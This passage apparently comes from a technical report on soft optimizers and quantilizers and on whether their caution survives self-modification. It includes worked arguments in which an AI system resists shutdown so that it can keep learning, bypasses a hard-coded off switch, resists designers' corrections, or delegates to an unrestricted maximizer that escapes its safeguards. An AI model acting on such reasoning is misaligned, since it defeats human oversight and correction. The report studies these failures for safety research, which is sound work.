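Armstrong later described an agent that isn't a maximizer and has no general tendency to become one. It wants its expected utility to fall between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose it will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it picks. Picking blindly gives 0.5 on average, and picking the larger gives 0.67. If both bounds are very close to 0.5, a maximizer would exceed the upper bound, so the agent rejects it as a successor.

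The design is a counterexample to the claim that every non-maximizer turns into a maximizer of its own utility function, but it offers little safety. In the three-plan example, an agent that aims for an expected proxy score between 0.9 and 1.1 could always pick a good plan, but it could also toss a fair coin between an ordinary plan and a flawed one, which gives an expected proxy score of 1 and an average true value of −2.5. The agent might also become a maximizer of a different function, such as one that equals 1 when U is within the bounds and 0 otherwise. In the two-number example, an agent that maximizes that function and breaks ties at random also averages 0.5.

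### The argument against stable randomization

A soft optimizer usually randomizes, and *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* begins with a general reason to think that a self-modifying agent would stop. Suppose the agent scores every policy by the expected value of a single bounded utility function U, and let M be the highest score available. For any choice probabilities p,

M − E[U] = Σ p(x)(M − U(x)) ≥ 0

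Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the total is zero only if p gives no probability to options that score less than M.

An agent that randomizes over options with unequal scores therefore gains by moving all the probability to the highest-scoring one. At β = 2 in the three-plan example, the expected proxy score is 0.50 and the highest score is 2, so an agent that counts only U gains 1.5 by rewriting itself to stop randomizing. The same holds for an agent that averages over several utility functions.

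*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* rejects the conclusion that every safety method relying on random choice fails once the agent can rewrite itself. That conclusion would hold if every agent scored policies by a single utility function, but some agents don't.

### Scores that favor randomizing

A worst-case agent scores a policy by its lowest expected value under any of the functions it considers. This score is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the weighted average of their scores. This holds because, under each function, the mixture's expected value is the weighted average of the two policies' expected values, and neither of those is below that policy's worst case. A mixture can also score higher than both policies. In the paperclip and staple example, either product alone guarantees 0, while the right mixture guarantees 0.47.

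A quantilizer's guaranteed value can fall sharply if it stops randomizing. Suppose the base policy in the three-plan example chooses equally among 1,000 individual plans, of which 900 are ordinary, 99 are good and one is flawed. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses equally among the top 100 and is guaranteed a true value of 0.94. If it always picked the same good plan, the adversary could use its whole error budget of 0.007 on that plan, lowering the plan's value by 7 points to −6. A maximizer, which always picks the flawed plan, is guaranteed only −5. The quantilizer therefore does strictly better than either replacement by its own worst-case standard.

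Concavity alone doesn't show whether an agent is soft out of distrust or to save computation. The free-energy score is concave too, because it subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence, whatever the reason for subtracting it. At a fixed information price, an agent that is soft only to save computation also prefers its random choice to a deterministic one. The two kinds of agent disagree about a successor with a higher β.

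| Reason for the agent's softness | Value of staying at β = 2 | Value of a successor at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation is costly | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| The proxy may be wrong | 0.26 | −0.53 |

The successor has an expected proxy score of 1.56 and uses 4.18 nats. For the first agent, a better processor cuts the successor's price per nat from 0.5 to 0.2. For the second agent, the price stays at 0.5, so the 4.18 nats cost 2.09, more than the successor's expected score. Ignoring the price of the processor, the first agent would gain 0.46 by being replaced and the second would lose 0.79.

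### After the coin has landed

A worst-case agent that prefers to randomize may reject the result once it sees it. Suppose the paperclip and staple agent tosses a weighted coin, planning to make paperclips on heads (47%) and staples on tails (53%), and the coin lands heads. If the agent now repeats its worst-case reasoning, making paperclips is worth 0, because the staple function might be the true one. Tossing the coin again is worth 0.47, so the agent tosses again, and it does the same after every toss.

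*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* avoids this by changing the utility functions as the agent learns what has happened. After a history h, which had probability P(h), the agent replaces each function f in its set with

P(h) × (the value of f from here on) + (what the other histories contribute to the expected value of f)

After heads, the two functions become:

| Action after heads | Paperclip function | Staple function | Worst case |
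|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 0.47 + 0 = 0.47 | 0 + 0.47 = 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Make staples | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.43 + 0.47 = 0.90 | 0 |

The staple function already gets 0.47 from the tails branch, where the agent would have made staples. The paperclip function gets nothing there, so the agent now makes paperclips, as planned.

Theorem 3 of the same post generalizes the example. In any environment and after any history, an agent that follows its updated set does at least as well, by its original worst-case standard, as one that switches to another utility function or set. The proof in *Infrafunctions Proofs* mostly unpacks the definition. The updated worst-case score of what the agent does after that history equals the original worst-case score of its whole policy, so the best continuation for the updated set is also the best for the original one.

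"At least as well" allows ties. After heads, an ordinary paperclip maximizer would also make paperclips and score 0.47, so if no other decision remains, the worst-case agent would lose nothing by becoming one. Theorem 3 therefore establishes reflective consistency but not stability, which requires that the possible replacements would do something worse, as the maximizer does in the three-plan example.

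Jeremy Gillen, in a comment on the post, doubts that keeping the same set of functions is what matters. He defines an agent as reflectively stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around its own safeguard. An ordinary quantilizer meets this standard if the proxy's average error over the base policy is small. A plan that scores well on the proxy but creates an optimizer with low true value has a large error, so the bound on average error implies that such plans are rare under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make such a plan at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy. This argument doesn't require a theorem about updating, but it depends entirely on the error bound.

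### The price of consistency

The update depends on what the agent would have done in histories that didn't happen, which *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* acknowledges is undesirable. To choose correctly after heads, the agent has to know what it would have done after tails and how likely tails was. Sally is in the same position when the host offers her 9 paperclips. They are enough if she considers only the present, but not if she counts the 8 she would have received after losing the toss.

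An agent can lose its guarantee if it is wrong about what it would have done in other histories. Suppose it sees heads and wrongly believes that it would have made paperclips after tails. It concludes that its policy already does well on the paperclip function, so it makes staples. But it would have made staples after tails too, so its policy is to always make staples, and its guaranteed value falls from 0.47 to 0.

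Quantilizers have a similar problem if the error bound covers complete histories. The adversary's damage is ε times the largest factor by which the agent has raised the probability of any history. If the agent has already made some other history ten times as likely, it can make the current one ten times as likely without increasing that damage. It can't tell whether it has done so by considering only the histories that are still possible. An agent with little computation may be unable to keep track of the others, even if it fully accepts the reasons for doing so.

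### Doubtful decision-makers in economics

Economists encountered the same difficulty with decision-makers who distrust their models of the world. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control*, answered critics who thought that such decision-makers would contradict their own earlier plans. In their framework, the agent has a benchmark model q of the world and imagines an opponent who distorts its probabilities. Under *constraint preferences*, the opponent can use only a fixed total number of nats. Under *multiplier preferences*, the opponent can distort as much as it likes but pays a price θ for each nat. The agent then scores a plan with utility u by

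min over p of E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖q)

The minimum is −θ log Σ q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ), where s runs over the possible states of the world. This is the soft-choice formula for the best attainable free energy, with β replaced by −1/θ. The sign is negative because the opponent shifts probability towards bad states, whereas a soft optimizer shifts it towards good options.

An agent is time-consistent if it never makes a plan that it will later want to revise in some foreseeable situation. Hansen and Sargent state that multiplier preferences are time-consistent by construction. Their formula works backwards from later dates to earlier ones and relies on three conditions:

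- The price θ stays the same over time.
- The agent discounts later penalties at the same rate as later utility.
- Each later penalty counts in proportion to the distorted probability of reaching that point.

Under these conditions, the total penalty splits into one penalty for each step, so the agent can evaluate the future without considering what might have happened instead.

Constraint preferences need more care. Suppose the cap is 0.1 nats and the benchmark gives some event a probability of 5%. Ignoring discounting, the opponent can reduce that to 0.1% using 0.046 nats. Any distortion after the event is then weighted by 0.1%, so the remaining 0.054 nats allow about 54 nats of distortion there. If the event happens and the agent reconsiders every distortion that the cap originally allowed, it faces an opponent that can use all 54 nats. Hansen and Sargent avoid this by making the agent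 inherit whatever part of the budget the earlier plan assigned to the event. They see little appeal in distorting the probability of something that has already happened. This makes the agent consistent, but it has to keep track of the remaining budget as part of its situation.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, found the general condition under which an agent sticks to its plans when its imagined opponent is penalized for distorting probabilities. The opponent must gain nothing by choosing one distortion now and changing it later, and the agent must update probabilities by Bayes' rule. Multiplier preferences meet this condition, but mean-variance preferences, the standard model in portfolio theory, do not. Mean-variance preferences also have a corresponding opponent, so having one doesn't guarantee that an agent will stick to its plans.

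For agents that use a fixed set of probability distributions, the condition reduces to rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose the probabilities at each step independently. Maccheroni and colleagues also mention a proposal by Hanany and Klibanoff that is consistent without this restriction. Their proposal gives up consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice, so its drawback resembles that of Theorem 3.

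The economic results concern doubts about the world, while the agents in this report doubt their utility function, but the penalties combine similarly. An agent that maximizes free energy over whole courses of action can choose its next step by considering only the future, because its KL penalty adds up step by step. As long as λ is fixed, it stays consistent without tracking other histories. This is an advantage over the quantilizer, whose single error budget covers every history.

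### Which modifications a maximizer would make

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues model an agent that chooses at each step both what to do in the world and which policy or utility function to use at the next step. They assume the agent can make any modification at any time, and measure its performance by its original utility function.

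"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three ways an agent can value the future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It gains by adopting a function that always equals 1, as a chess program might do by exploiting a bug in its interface. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but doesn't realize that modifications will change its behavior. It is indifferent to them and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how its modified self would act. A realistic chess program would not use the bug to change its utility function, because its future self would win fewer games.

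Everitt and colleagues prove that every modification a realistic agent makes leaves its later choices optimal by its original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties. A satisficer has no such guarantee, because it finds every successor above the threshold equally acceptable.

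The theorem applies to the agent's utility function, not to its softness. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove a rule that makes it explore at random, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. If designers added a rule for soft choice on top of a single utility function, the agent would remove it for the same reason. Softness can last only if it is part of the standard the agent uses to judge its successors.

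Building distrust into the agent's own standard has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct its utility function. An agent with stable distrust would likewise resist changes to its level of distrust. In the three-plan example, an agent with a distrust-based β of 2 loses, by its own measure, 0.79 if its designers raise β to 5 and 0.06 if they lower β to 1 because they have discovered that the proxy is worse than they thought. The agent would welcome a change only if its own standard required it to take the designers' discovery into account.

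### Errors that compound and errors that don't

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agents make small mistakes. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future utility by a factor γ per step. Its total discounted utility from any step onward is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

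Suppose first that the agent makes errors in choosing. At the start, its expected discounted utility is within ε of the best possible. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t, self-modification can cost the agent as much as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

in expected future utility, counted from step t. A loss of δ at step t looks like a loss of only γ^(t−1)δ from the start, so it can be very large and still fall within the agent's original tolerance. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and chose to within ε in every situation, would never lose more than ε.

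Now suppose that the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, which differs from the correct one by at most ε at every step. Its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and this limit doesn't grow with time. The agent sees no benefit in a modification that makes it worse at pursuing its almost correct goal. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limits are:

| Step | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
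| Errors in choosing | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Errors in the utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Errors in choosing are the smaller problem at first but become the larger one at step 30. By step 67, the agent may have lost everything it could still obtain. Tětek and colleagues show that a loss close to this limit is possible by constructing an agent that replaces itself at every step. With these numbers, it acts perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing forever, yet it loses only 0.0096 as measured from the start. Wrong beliefs about the world don't compound either, though their limit is higher. If the agent's predictions are off by at most 0.01 in probability at every step, it can lose up to 1.65.

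These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. The growth also comes from discounting. The late losses hardly matter to designers who discount the future as heavily as the agent does, but they do matter if the designers chose γ = 0.9 merely to make planning easier.

### Cost, distrust and the two kinds of error

The results of Tětek and colleagues fit the contrast between scarce computation and distrust in one respect. An agent that is soft only because computation is scarce makes errors by its own standard, while one that is soft because it distrusts its proxy may be choosing perfectly by its own standard. When there are no such errors (ε = 0), the compounding disappears, and they recover the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, apart from events of probability zero.

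However, the argument about computation predicts that a cost-based agent will become a sharper optimizer of U, whereas the agent that Tětek and colleagues construct becomes worse at pursuing U, until it takes the worst action at every step. Under their theorem, an agent that makes errors when it chooses actions could drift in many directions, so expecting it to become sharper requires a separate reason, such as the gain from a higher β.

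Their agent with a wrong utility function maximizes that function with full confidence, so it isn't soft. The result shows only that self-modification doesn't make its error worse, not that an agent which doubts its utility function will go on doubting it. The theorem also limits the largest error at any step, which gives a worst-case agent no reason to be soft. In the three-plan example, the proxy is wrong by 7 about flawed plans, which is the full distance between the best and worst scores. If designers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the error would be 1, and the formula would allow a loss of 20, although the agent can lose at most 10.

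Tětek and colleagues leave the free-energy model of Ortega and colleagues to future work. They expect that an agent whose random errors are usually small but occasionally large would need a quite different analysis. They also ask whether an agent that knew about its errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

A real agent that distrusts its proxy would also make some errors in choosing, because working out the worst case takes computation. Its distrust could then wear away in the way Tětek and colleagues describe. Suppose a quantilizer faces one decision like the three-plan example at each step, with a separate error bound for each decision. It guarantees 0.94 per decision, while a maximizer guarantees −5. If the discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the quantilizer tolerates a loss of 0.01 by its own standard, it could rewrite itself as a maximizer from the 84th decision on. Discounted to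 the first decision, that change would lower its guaranteed value by 0.0095, which is within its tolerance.

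## What could wear distrust away

An agent can keep deciding in the same way and still lose the protection that distrust provides. Evidence may remove its doubts about the proxy, or the agent may delegate its work to a system that has no such doubts. The agent may also gain options for which nobody has checked the proxy, and the people who run it can raise β.

### Learning until the doubt is gone

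If an agent's distrust is ordinary uncertainty, evidence reduces it, and computation helps the agent learn more from the evidence. Suppose an averaging agent in the three-plan example thinks there is a 20% chance that the plans scoring 2 are flawed, so it picks good plans. The plans scoring 2 then pass a test that sound plans are twice as likely to pass as flawed ones. The agent now thinks the chance of a flaw is 11%, which is below the threshold of 1/7 (about 14%), so it then always picks a plan scoring 2.

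Some researchers hoped that uncertainty of this kind would make AI systems accept correction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a system tries to help a human whose values it must infer from their behavior. If the human reaches for the off switch, the system learns that its plan was probably bad, so it has a reason to allow the shutdown.

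Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argues that this reason doesn't last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with a system that considers three utility functions. While it is pursuing the first, its programmers move to shut it down. The system concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose pursuing the true function is worth 1 to the system, pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, and the humans would achieve 0.6 on their own. Finding out which function is true would reduce the value the system achieves by 0.05.

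| What the system does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursues one of the two remaining functions | 0.5 |
| Divides its effort between them | 0.5 |
| Allows the shutdown | 0.6 |
| Avoids the shutdown, learns which function is true and pursues it | 0.95 |

The system would let the humans switch it off if it didn't have the last option, which gives it a reason to resist now so that it can learn later.

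Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve would not keep the system deferring to humans. The system defers only if it believes that humans act on the true function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If no observation could identify the true function, the system would average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed function.

The evidence can also lead the system to the wrong answer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both numbers exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. Half of the time the payoff is −50, which lowers the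 human's expected payoff by 2.5, more than the human can gain in all the other cases.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system can ignore it. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the switch, the human can get an expected payoff of 0.9, but a faulty system will bypass the switch if it finds a way. Carey points out that the earlier theorems about deference assume correct beliefs, while this system's beliefs never converge on the truth. *Human Control* (2023) concludes that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

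### Russell's reply

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell's system starts from a weak prior, which rules out very little, and converges gradually. While it can still learn, it chooses cautious actions, asks permission and observes more. If it isn't sure that the human would allow an action, its best choice is to announce the action and leave the off switch within reach. Russell applies the same reasoning to "keep observing". Observing raises no problem if it is certain to be harmless, but if it might use scarce resources or get in somebody's way, the system has a reason to ask first.

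Russell adds that the system could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior had excluded the right one. If it settled on a function that gave people 99.9% of the attainable value, they would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop exploring before it is certain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. Yudkowsky also expects that any learning rule people can state today would end up far from human values. A system with a perfect rule would do the right thing, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

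Both accept that the caution fades as the system learns, but they disagree about whether anyone will still need it by then. Russell's 99.9% is a stronger assumption than it may appear, because it describes the outcome rather than how often the two functions agree. In the three-plan example, the proxy is correct for 99.9% of the base policy, and a maximizer still gets −5.

### Distrust that evidence cannot change

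*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* instead treats the quantilizer's proxy as "unfixably corrupted" and assumes nothing about the true value except that the proxy's average error over the base policy is small. The quantilizer doesn't spread probability over rival hypotheses, so evidence can't make it confident in one of them.

Jeremy Gillen's proposal for measuring the proxy's reliability has the same feature. One reader worried that the agent would treat human values as a fact about the world and become arbitrarily certain that it had found them. The reader withdrew the objection after Gillen replied that the agent's distribution over utility functions stays fixed throughout deployment, and that the agent uses it to find a worst-case lower bound.

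A drawback of fixed distrust is that the agent can't benefit from better information. If the designers repair the proxy so that the plans scoring 2 really are worth 2, an agent that learns this gets 2 per decision. A quantilizer that keeps q = 0.1 still picks those plans only 1% of the time and averages 1.01.

But a learner that becomes wrongly convinced gets −5, while the quantilizer gets 0.94. If the learner's conviction is wrong with probability r, the learner averages 2 − 7r and the quantilizer averages 1.01 − 0.07r. These are equal at r = 1/7, so learning is the better design only if the evidence that convinces the learner is misleading less than about 14% of the time.

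The designers can still update the bound themselves and give the agent a new q. This makes their first estimate less critical, but the *AISC team report* notes that there may be no reliable way to update beliefs about values after deployment, in which case the agent's behavior depends heavily on its prior.

The same reader asked whether an agent could consult people without eliminating its uncertainty. Another commenter guessed that unlimited feedback would produce an agent with the right goals, though not a correctable one. The reader objected that the highest-rated plan might deceive the raters or hack the computer that records their answers. An agent that learns from ratings has a reason to influence them, unlike an agent with a fixed bound.

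### Handing the work to a harder optimizer

An agent whose own choices stay soft might still build or hire something that maximizes. In a comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Gillen says the default way for an agent to get a difficult task done is to create new optimization procedures, which don't normally inherit its safeguards.

Suppose an agent with a distrust-based β of 2 faces 100 decisions like the three-plan example, and its base policy gives a 1% chance to building a maximizer that would make all 100 choices. If the KL penalty covers only the agent's own actions, building the maximizer incurs a single penalty of 4.6 nats, which is 2.3 units when divided by β. The maximizer's 100 flawed plans score 200 in total, so the agent values delegation at about 198, but values making the choices itself at only 26. It therefore delegates almost every time, and the designers get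 a true value of −500 instead of 27.

If the penalty also covers the maximizer's choices, each flawed plan adds another 6.9 nats to the penalty. Delegation is then worth about −148, and the agent does the work itself. Gillen states a similar condition for worst-case agents. Such an agent can work out that creating an optimizer is bad if its set of utility functions treats the actions of agents it creates like its own, or if unfamiliar states of the world make it more uncertain. It would then build successors that randomize as it does.

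A quantilizer can avoid delegation without examining the successor, but only if delegation is rare under its base policy. A base policy that imitates programmers could conceivably put 5% of its probability on plans to build a maximizer, and those plans could then make up half of the choices of a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Another commenter imagined a base policy equally likely to build a quantilizer and a plain optimizer, and saw no reason for the agent to prefer the quantilizer. The plain optimizer would presumably score higher on the proxy.

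An accurate error bound would reveal the problem. If 5% of plans had an error of 7, the average error would be at least 0.35, which is too large to justify any departure from the base policy. The bound would therefore protect the designers from the quantilizer, but the base policy itself would still build a maximizer 5% of the time.

The limit also has to apply to the whole course of action. Suppose building a maximizer takes five steps, and the base policy has a 10% chance of completing each step once the previous one is done. The base policy completes all five once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 to the whole course of action completes them at most once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 separately at every step can make each step certain, so it can build the maximizer every time.

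Gillen's best guess at a remedy is to draw simple, conservative boundaries around familiar plans and familiar states of the world. When the agent crosses one, the imaginary adversary gains more power to lower the value of the outcome. The agent could learn simple boundaries from fairly few examples.

If the remedy's boundaries apply to everything that happens in the world, the agent has an incentive to stop people from doing things that lead to unfamiliar situations. Gillen doubts that designers can avoid this, because an agent that takes responsibility for what its successors do will tend to treat all other consequences the same way. Boundaries that cover only the agent's own policy mostly avoid the problem, but then the designers have to work out the consequences of most policies in advance.

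### Options that nobody checked

A soft agent never picks an option that has zero probability under its base policy, so a new ability is dangerous only once the base policy includes it. Designers could include it when they broaden the base policy to make the agent more useful. The ability could also enter without any change to the list of plans. For example, "Write a program to solve this" is a harmless plan while the agent can write only weak programs, but it could become dangerous once the agent can write stronger ones.

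The table shows two ways in which new abilities could change the three-plan example while the agent's settings stay the same.

| Change | Average true value at β = 2 | Average true value of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Flawed plans rise from 0.1% to 1% of the base policy | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Flawed plans score 4 instead of 2 | −3.07 | 0.94 |

In the second row, every β above zero does worse than the base policy. In the third row, the free-energy agent does worse because its odds depend on the size of the scores, while the quantilizer depends only on their order. The level of safety can therefore change even when β stays the same.

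The obvious reply is to check again. If flawed plans have risen to 1% of the base policy, 300 new checks will have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they are still at 0.1% but now score 4, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance.

### When learning guarantees survive self-modification

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a formal version of this problem from learning theory in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their system learns to make predictions from examples and can also modify how it learns. They ask when it can keep the standard guarantee that, with enough examples, it will probably come close to the best predictor in its family, whatever distribution the examples come from.

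The answer depends on capacity, which is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. A predictor that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree up to d has a VC dimension of d + 1. If the system keeps raising the degree because each increase fits its data better, its capacity grows without limit.

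Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if the VC dimension of the union of all families the system could reach stays below some finite bound. Bounding each family separately isn't enough, because the union can have a much larger capacity. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the bound.

Faster hardware doesn't affect this result, because moving to an equivalent but faster computer changes how long learning takes, not how many examples it needs. By analogy, a faster processor doesn't in itself undermine an error bound that designers measured earlier, but it does when it brings new options within reach.

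Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule for deciding which modifications to accept:

- Error on a separate set of validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between validation error and true error, and τ is a safety margin.
- The new family of predictors must stay within a larger family whose capacity is capped, and which the designers fixed before looking at the validation examples.

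The old and new predictors' validation errors can each be off by up to ε, so a fall of 2ε + τ implies that the true error fell by at least τ. With ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.02, the validation error has to fall by at least 0.08 for each modification. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best attainable is 0.10, the system can make at most ten modifications.

For a soft agent, a similar rule would release new options only after fresh checks showed that true value had risen by more than the margin of error, and only within a range the designers had fixed beforehand. The analogy is limited, partly because the theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's actions change the situations it will face. The theorem also concerns worst-case guarantees, and large neural networks often generalize well without them. Finally, the first gate depends on the quality of the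 validation data. If those data contain proxy scores rather than judgments of true value, an agent can pass both gates while getting better at exploiting the proxy.

The gates need protection too, because an agent that can edit the rule may have an incentive to loosen it. A second rule to guard the first has the same weakness. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, suggest putting the gate outside the agent's reach, for example in hardware or an external approval system. They also want the agent to have uncertainty about human goals that it can't modify. This resembles the quantilizer's fixed distrust and would presumably have a similar drawback if the uncertainty could never shrink.

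Their evidence that continued optimization makes a system harder to correct is weak. In a small synthetic experiment, they trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After both received the same corrective training, accuracy on new examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The variation around each figure was more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

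### Operators who raise β a little at a time

None of these safeguards restrains the people who set β. One reader of Gillen's proposal warned that they will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly harder. Each increase does little damage, and by the time they notice they have crossed a threshold, it may be too late.

The three-plan example shows why the temptation is strong. The average true value peaks near β = 1.9, and the table gives the effect of raising β by 0.1 from that point and from three higher values.

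| Increase in β | Change in average proxy score | Change in average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 to 2.0 | +0.031 | −0.001 |
| 2.4 to 2.5 | +0.035 | −0.023 |
| 2.9 to 3.0 | +0.037 | −0.057 |
| 3.9 to 4.0 | +0.037 | −0.135 |

Each step raises the proxy score by about the same amount, while the loss in true value starts out very small and grows. The loss is also much harder to measure. For the step from 1.9 to 2.0, the operators would need about 2,600 decisions at each setting before the rise in the proxy score was twice its standard error. They would need about ten million to measure the fall in true value to the same standard, and a person would have to judge every one.

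They would do better to compare each new setting with the original one instead of the previous one. By β = 2.9, the average true value has fallen by 0.22 from its peak, and judging about 350 decisions at each setting would reveal the drop. But they would learn this only after they had gone too far, and in a real case the first flawed plan might do irreversible harm.

Gillen proposes calculating q from the measured error bound instead of choosing it by hand, which he hopes will make people less tempted to adjust it. An operator who wanted the agent to optimize harder would then have to produce better evidence about the proxy or openly override the calculation. Gillen concedes that the limit reduces what the agent can do and that people will still be tempted to bypass it.

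## Agents that are soft for both reasons, and how to tell which

An agent could pay for its computation and also distrust its proxy. Suppose it gives up λ(cost) for each nat because deliberation uses computation, and a further λ(distrust) because the proxy may be wrong. If both penalties measure the KL divergence from the same base policy, the agent maximizes

E[U] − (λ(cost) + λ(distrust)) × KL(p‖p₀)

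This is the free-energy formula with one combined price, so

1/β = λ(cost) + λ(distrust)

If both prices are 0.5, the agent in the three-plan example has β = 1. As the price of computation falls to 0, β rises to 2 and stops there, because the distrust remains. Without distrust, β is 1/λ(cost), which grows without limit as that price falls.

| Price of computation, λ(cost) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
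|---|---|---|---|---|
| β with λ(distrust) = 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Average true value with distrust | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| β without distrust | 2 | 4 | 10 | ∞ |
| Average true value without distrust | 0.27 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

At a price of 0.5, the agent without distrust does slightly better, but only because the price happens to keep it near the best β. Distrust also weakens the incentive to seek computation. Free computation is worth 0.10 per decision to the agent that starts at β = 1 for both reasons, compared with 1.84 to an agent that starts there only because of the price.

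A large cost term can hide a distrust term that is too small. With λ(distrust) = 0.2 and λ(cost) = 0.5, β is about 1.4 and the average true value is 0.25, which looks fine. If computation becomes free, λ(cost) drops to 0, β rises to 5, and the average true value falls to −2.5. Designers who tested the agent only at the higher λ(cost) would see no sign of the problem.

### When the penalties don't add

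The sum assumes that computation has a price per nat. If the agent has a hard cap on nats instead, only the tighter of the two limits, the cap or the distrust, affects how hard it optimizes. With λ(distrust) = 0.5 and no cap, the agent uses 0.47 nats at β = 2. A cap of 0.08 nats would hold it at β = 1, and a cap above 0.47 nats would have no effect.

Distrust can also take a form similar to Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, in which an imaginary opponent distorts the agent's beliefs about the world and is penalized for each nat of distortion. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) combines this with the usual KL penalty on the policy for deliberation, and gives each reason its own parameter. Distrust changes how the actions score, while the computation penalty determines how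 sharply the agent chooses among those scores. With no computation penalty and unlimited distrust, the agent always takes the action with the best worst case.

The same treatment works for doubts about value. Suppose the agent in the three-plan example thinks that the plans scoring 2 have a 10% chance of being worth −5. On average they are worth 1.3, which is still more than a good plan. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the opponent can push their value down to −2.7. As computation becomes free, this agent's β rises without limit, but it settles on good plans and gets a true value of 1. An agent can therefore choose very sharply and still distrust its proxy. This distrust can fade as the agent learns. With unlimited data, the beliefs of Grau-Moya and colleagues' agent converge on the true model, provided that it was among the models the agent considered.

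### Three tests

An observer who knows the scores and the base policy can infer β from the agent's choices. At β = 1, the agent picks ordinary plans 76% of the time, good ones 23% and flawed ones 0.6%. But any two prices that add up to 1 produce these figures, so the observer can't tell how much of the softness comes from distrust. More generally, Ortega and colleagues point out in a footnote that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximizes. To separate the reasons, the observer has to change something and watch what the agent does.

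The simplest test is to change the price of computation. Suppose three agents have β = 1, one soft because of that price, one because of distrust and one because of both equally. If the price halves, β rises to 2 for the first, stays at 1 for the second and rises to 1.33 for the third. With about 330 choices at each price, the third agent's average proxy score would rise by twice the standard error, which is enough to detect the change. With several prices, the observer can plot 1/β against the price and extend the line to a price of zero to find how much softness doesn't come from the price of computation.

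Softness that remains whatever the price of computation need not come from distrust. A programmer may have added random exploration, for example. An agent like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues describe would have no such softness despite its distrust. An agent with a hard cap might not react to a small change in price.

The observer could instead change the evidence about the proxy, for instance by showing the agent a thousand new checks that found no errors. A rise in β would then suggest distrust but not prove it. An agent that takes averages may react to an unreliable proxy by shrinking all its scores towards the same value, which looks like a lower β. Better evidence would therefore raise the apparent β even if the agent were soft only to save computation. If β doesn't move, the agent may still be distrustful, because a quantilizer with a fixed q ignores such evidence by design.

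The choices that changed help show whether the agent has changed β or revised the scores of particular plans. A fall in λ(distrust) raises the odds of both good and flawed plans over ordinary ones. If the new evidence concerns only the plans that score 2, and only their odds change, the agent has revised their scores without changing β.

In a third test, each of the three agents can switch permanently to a higher fixed β and is given all the computation it needs, without using any of its own resources.

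| Reason for starting at β = 1 | Value of declining | Value of β = 2 | Value of β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
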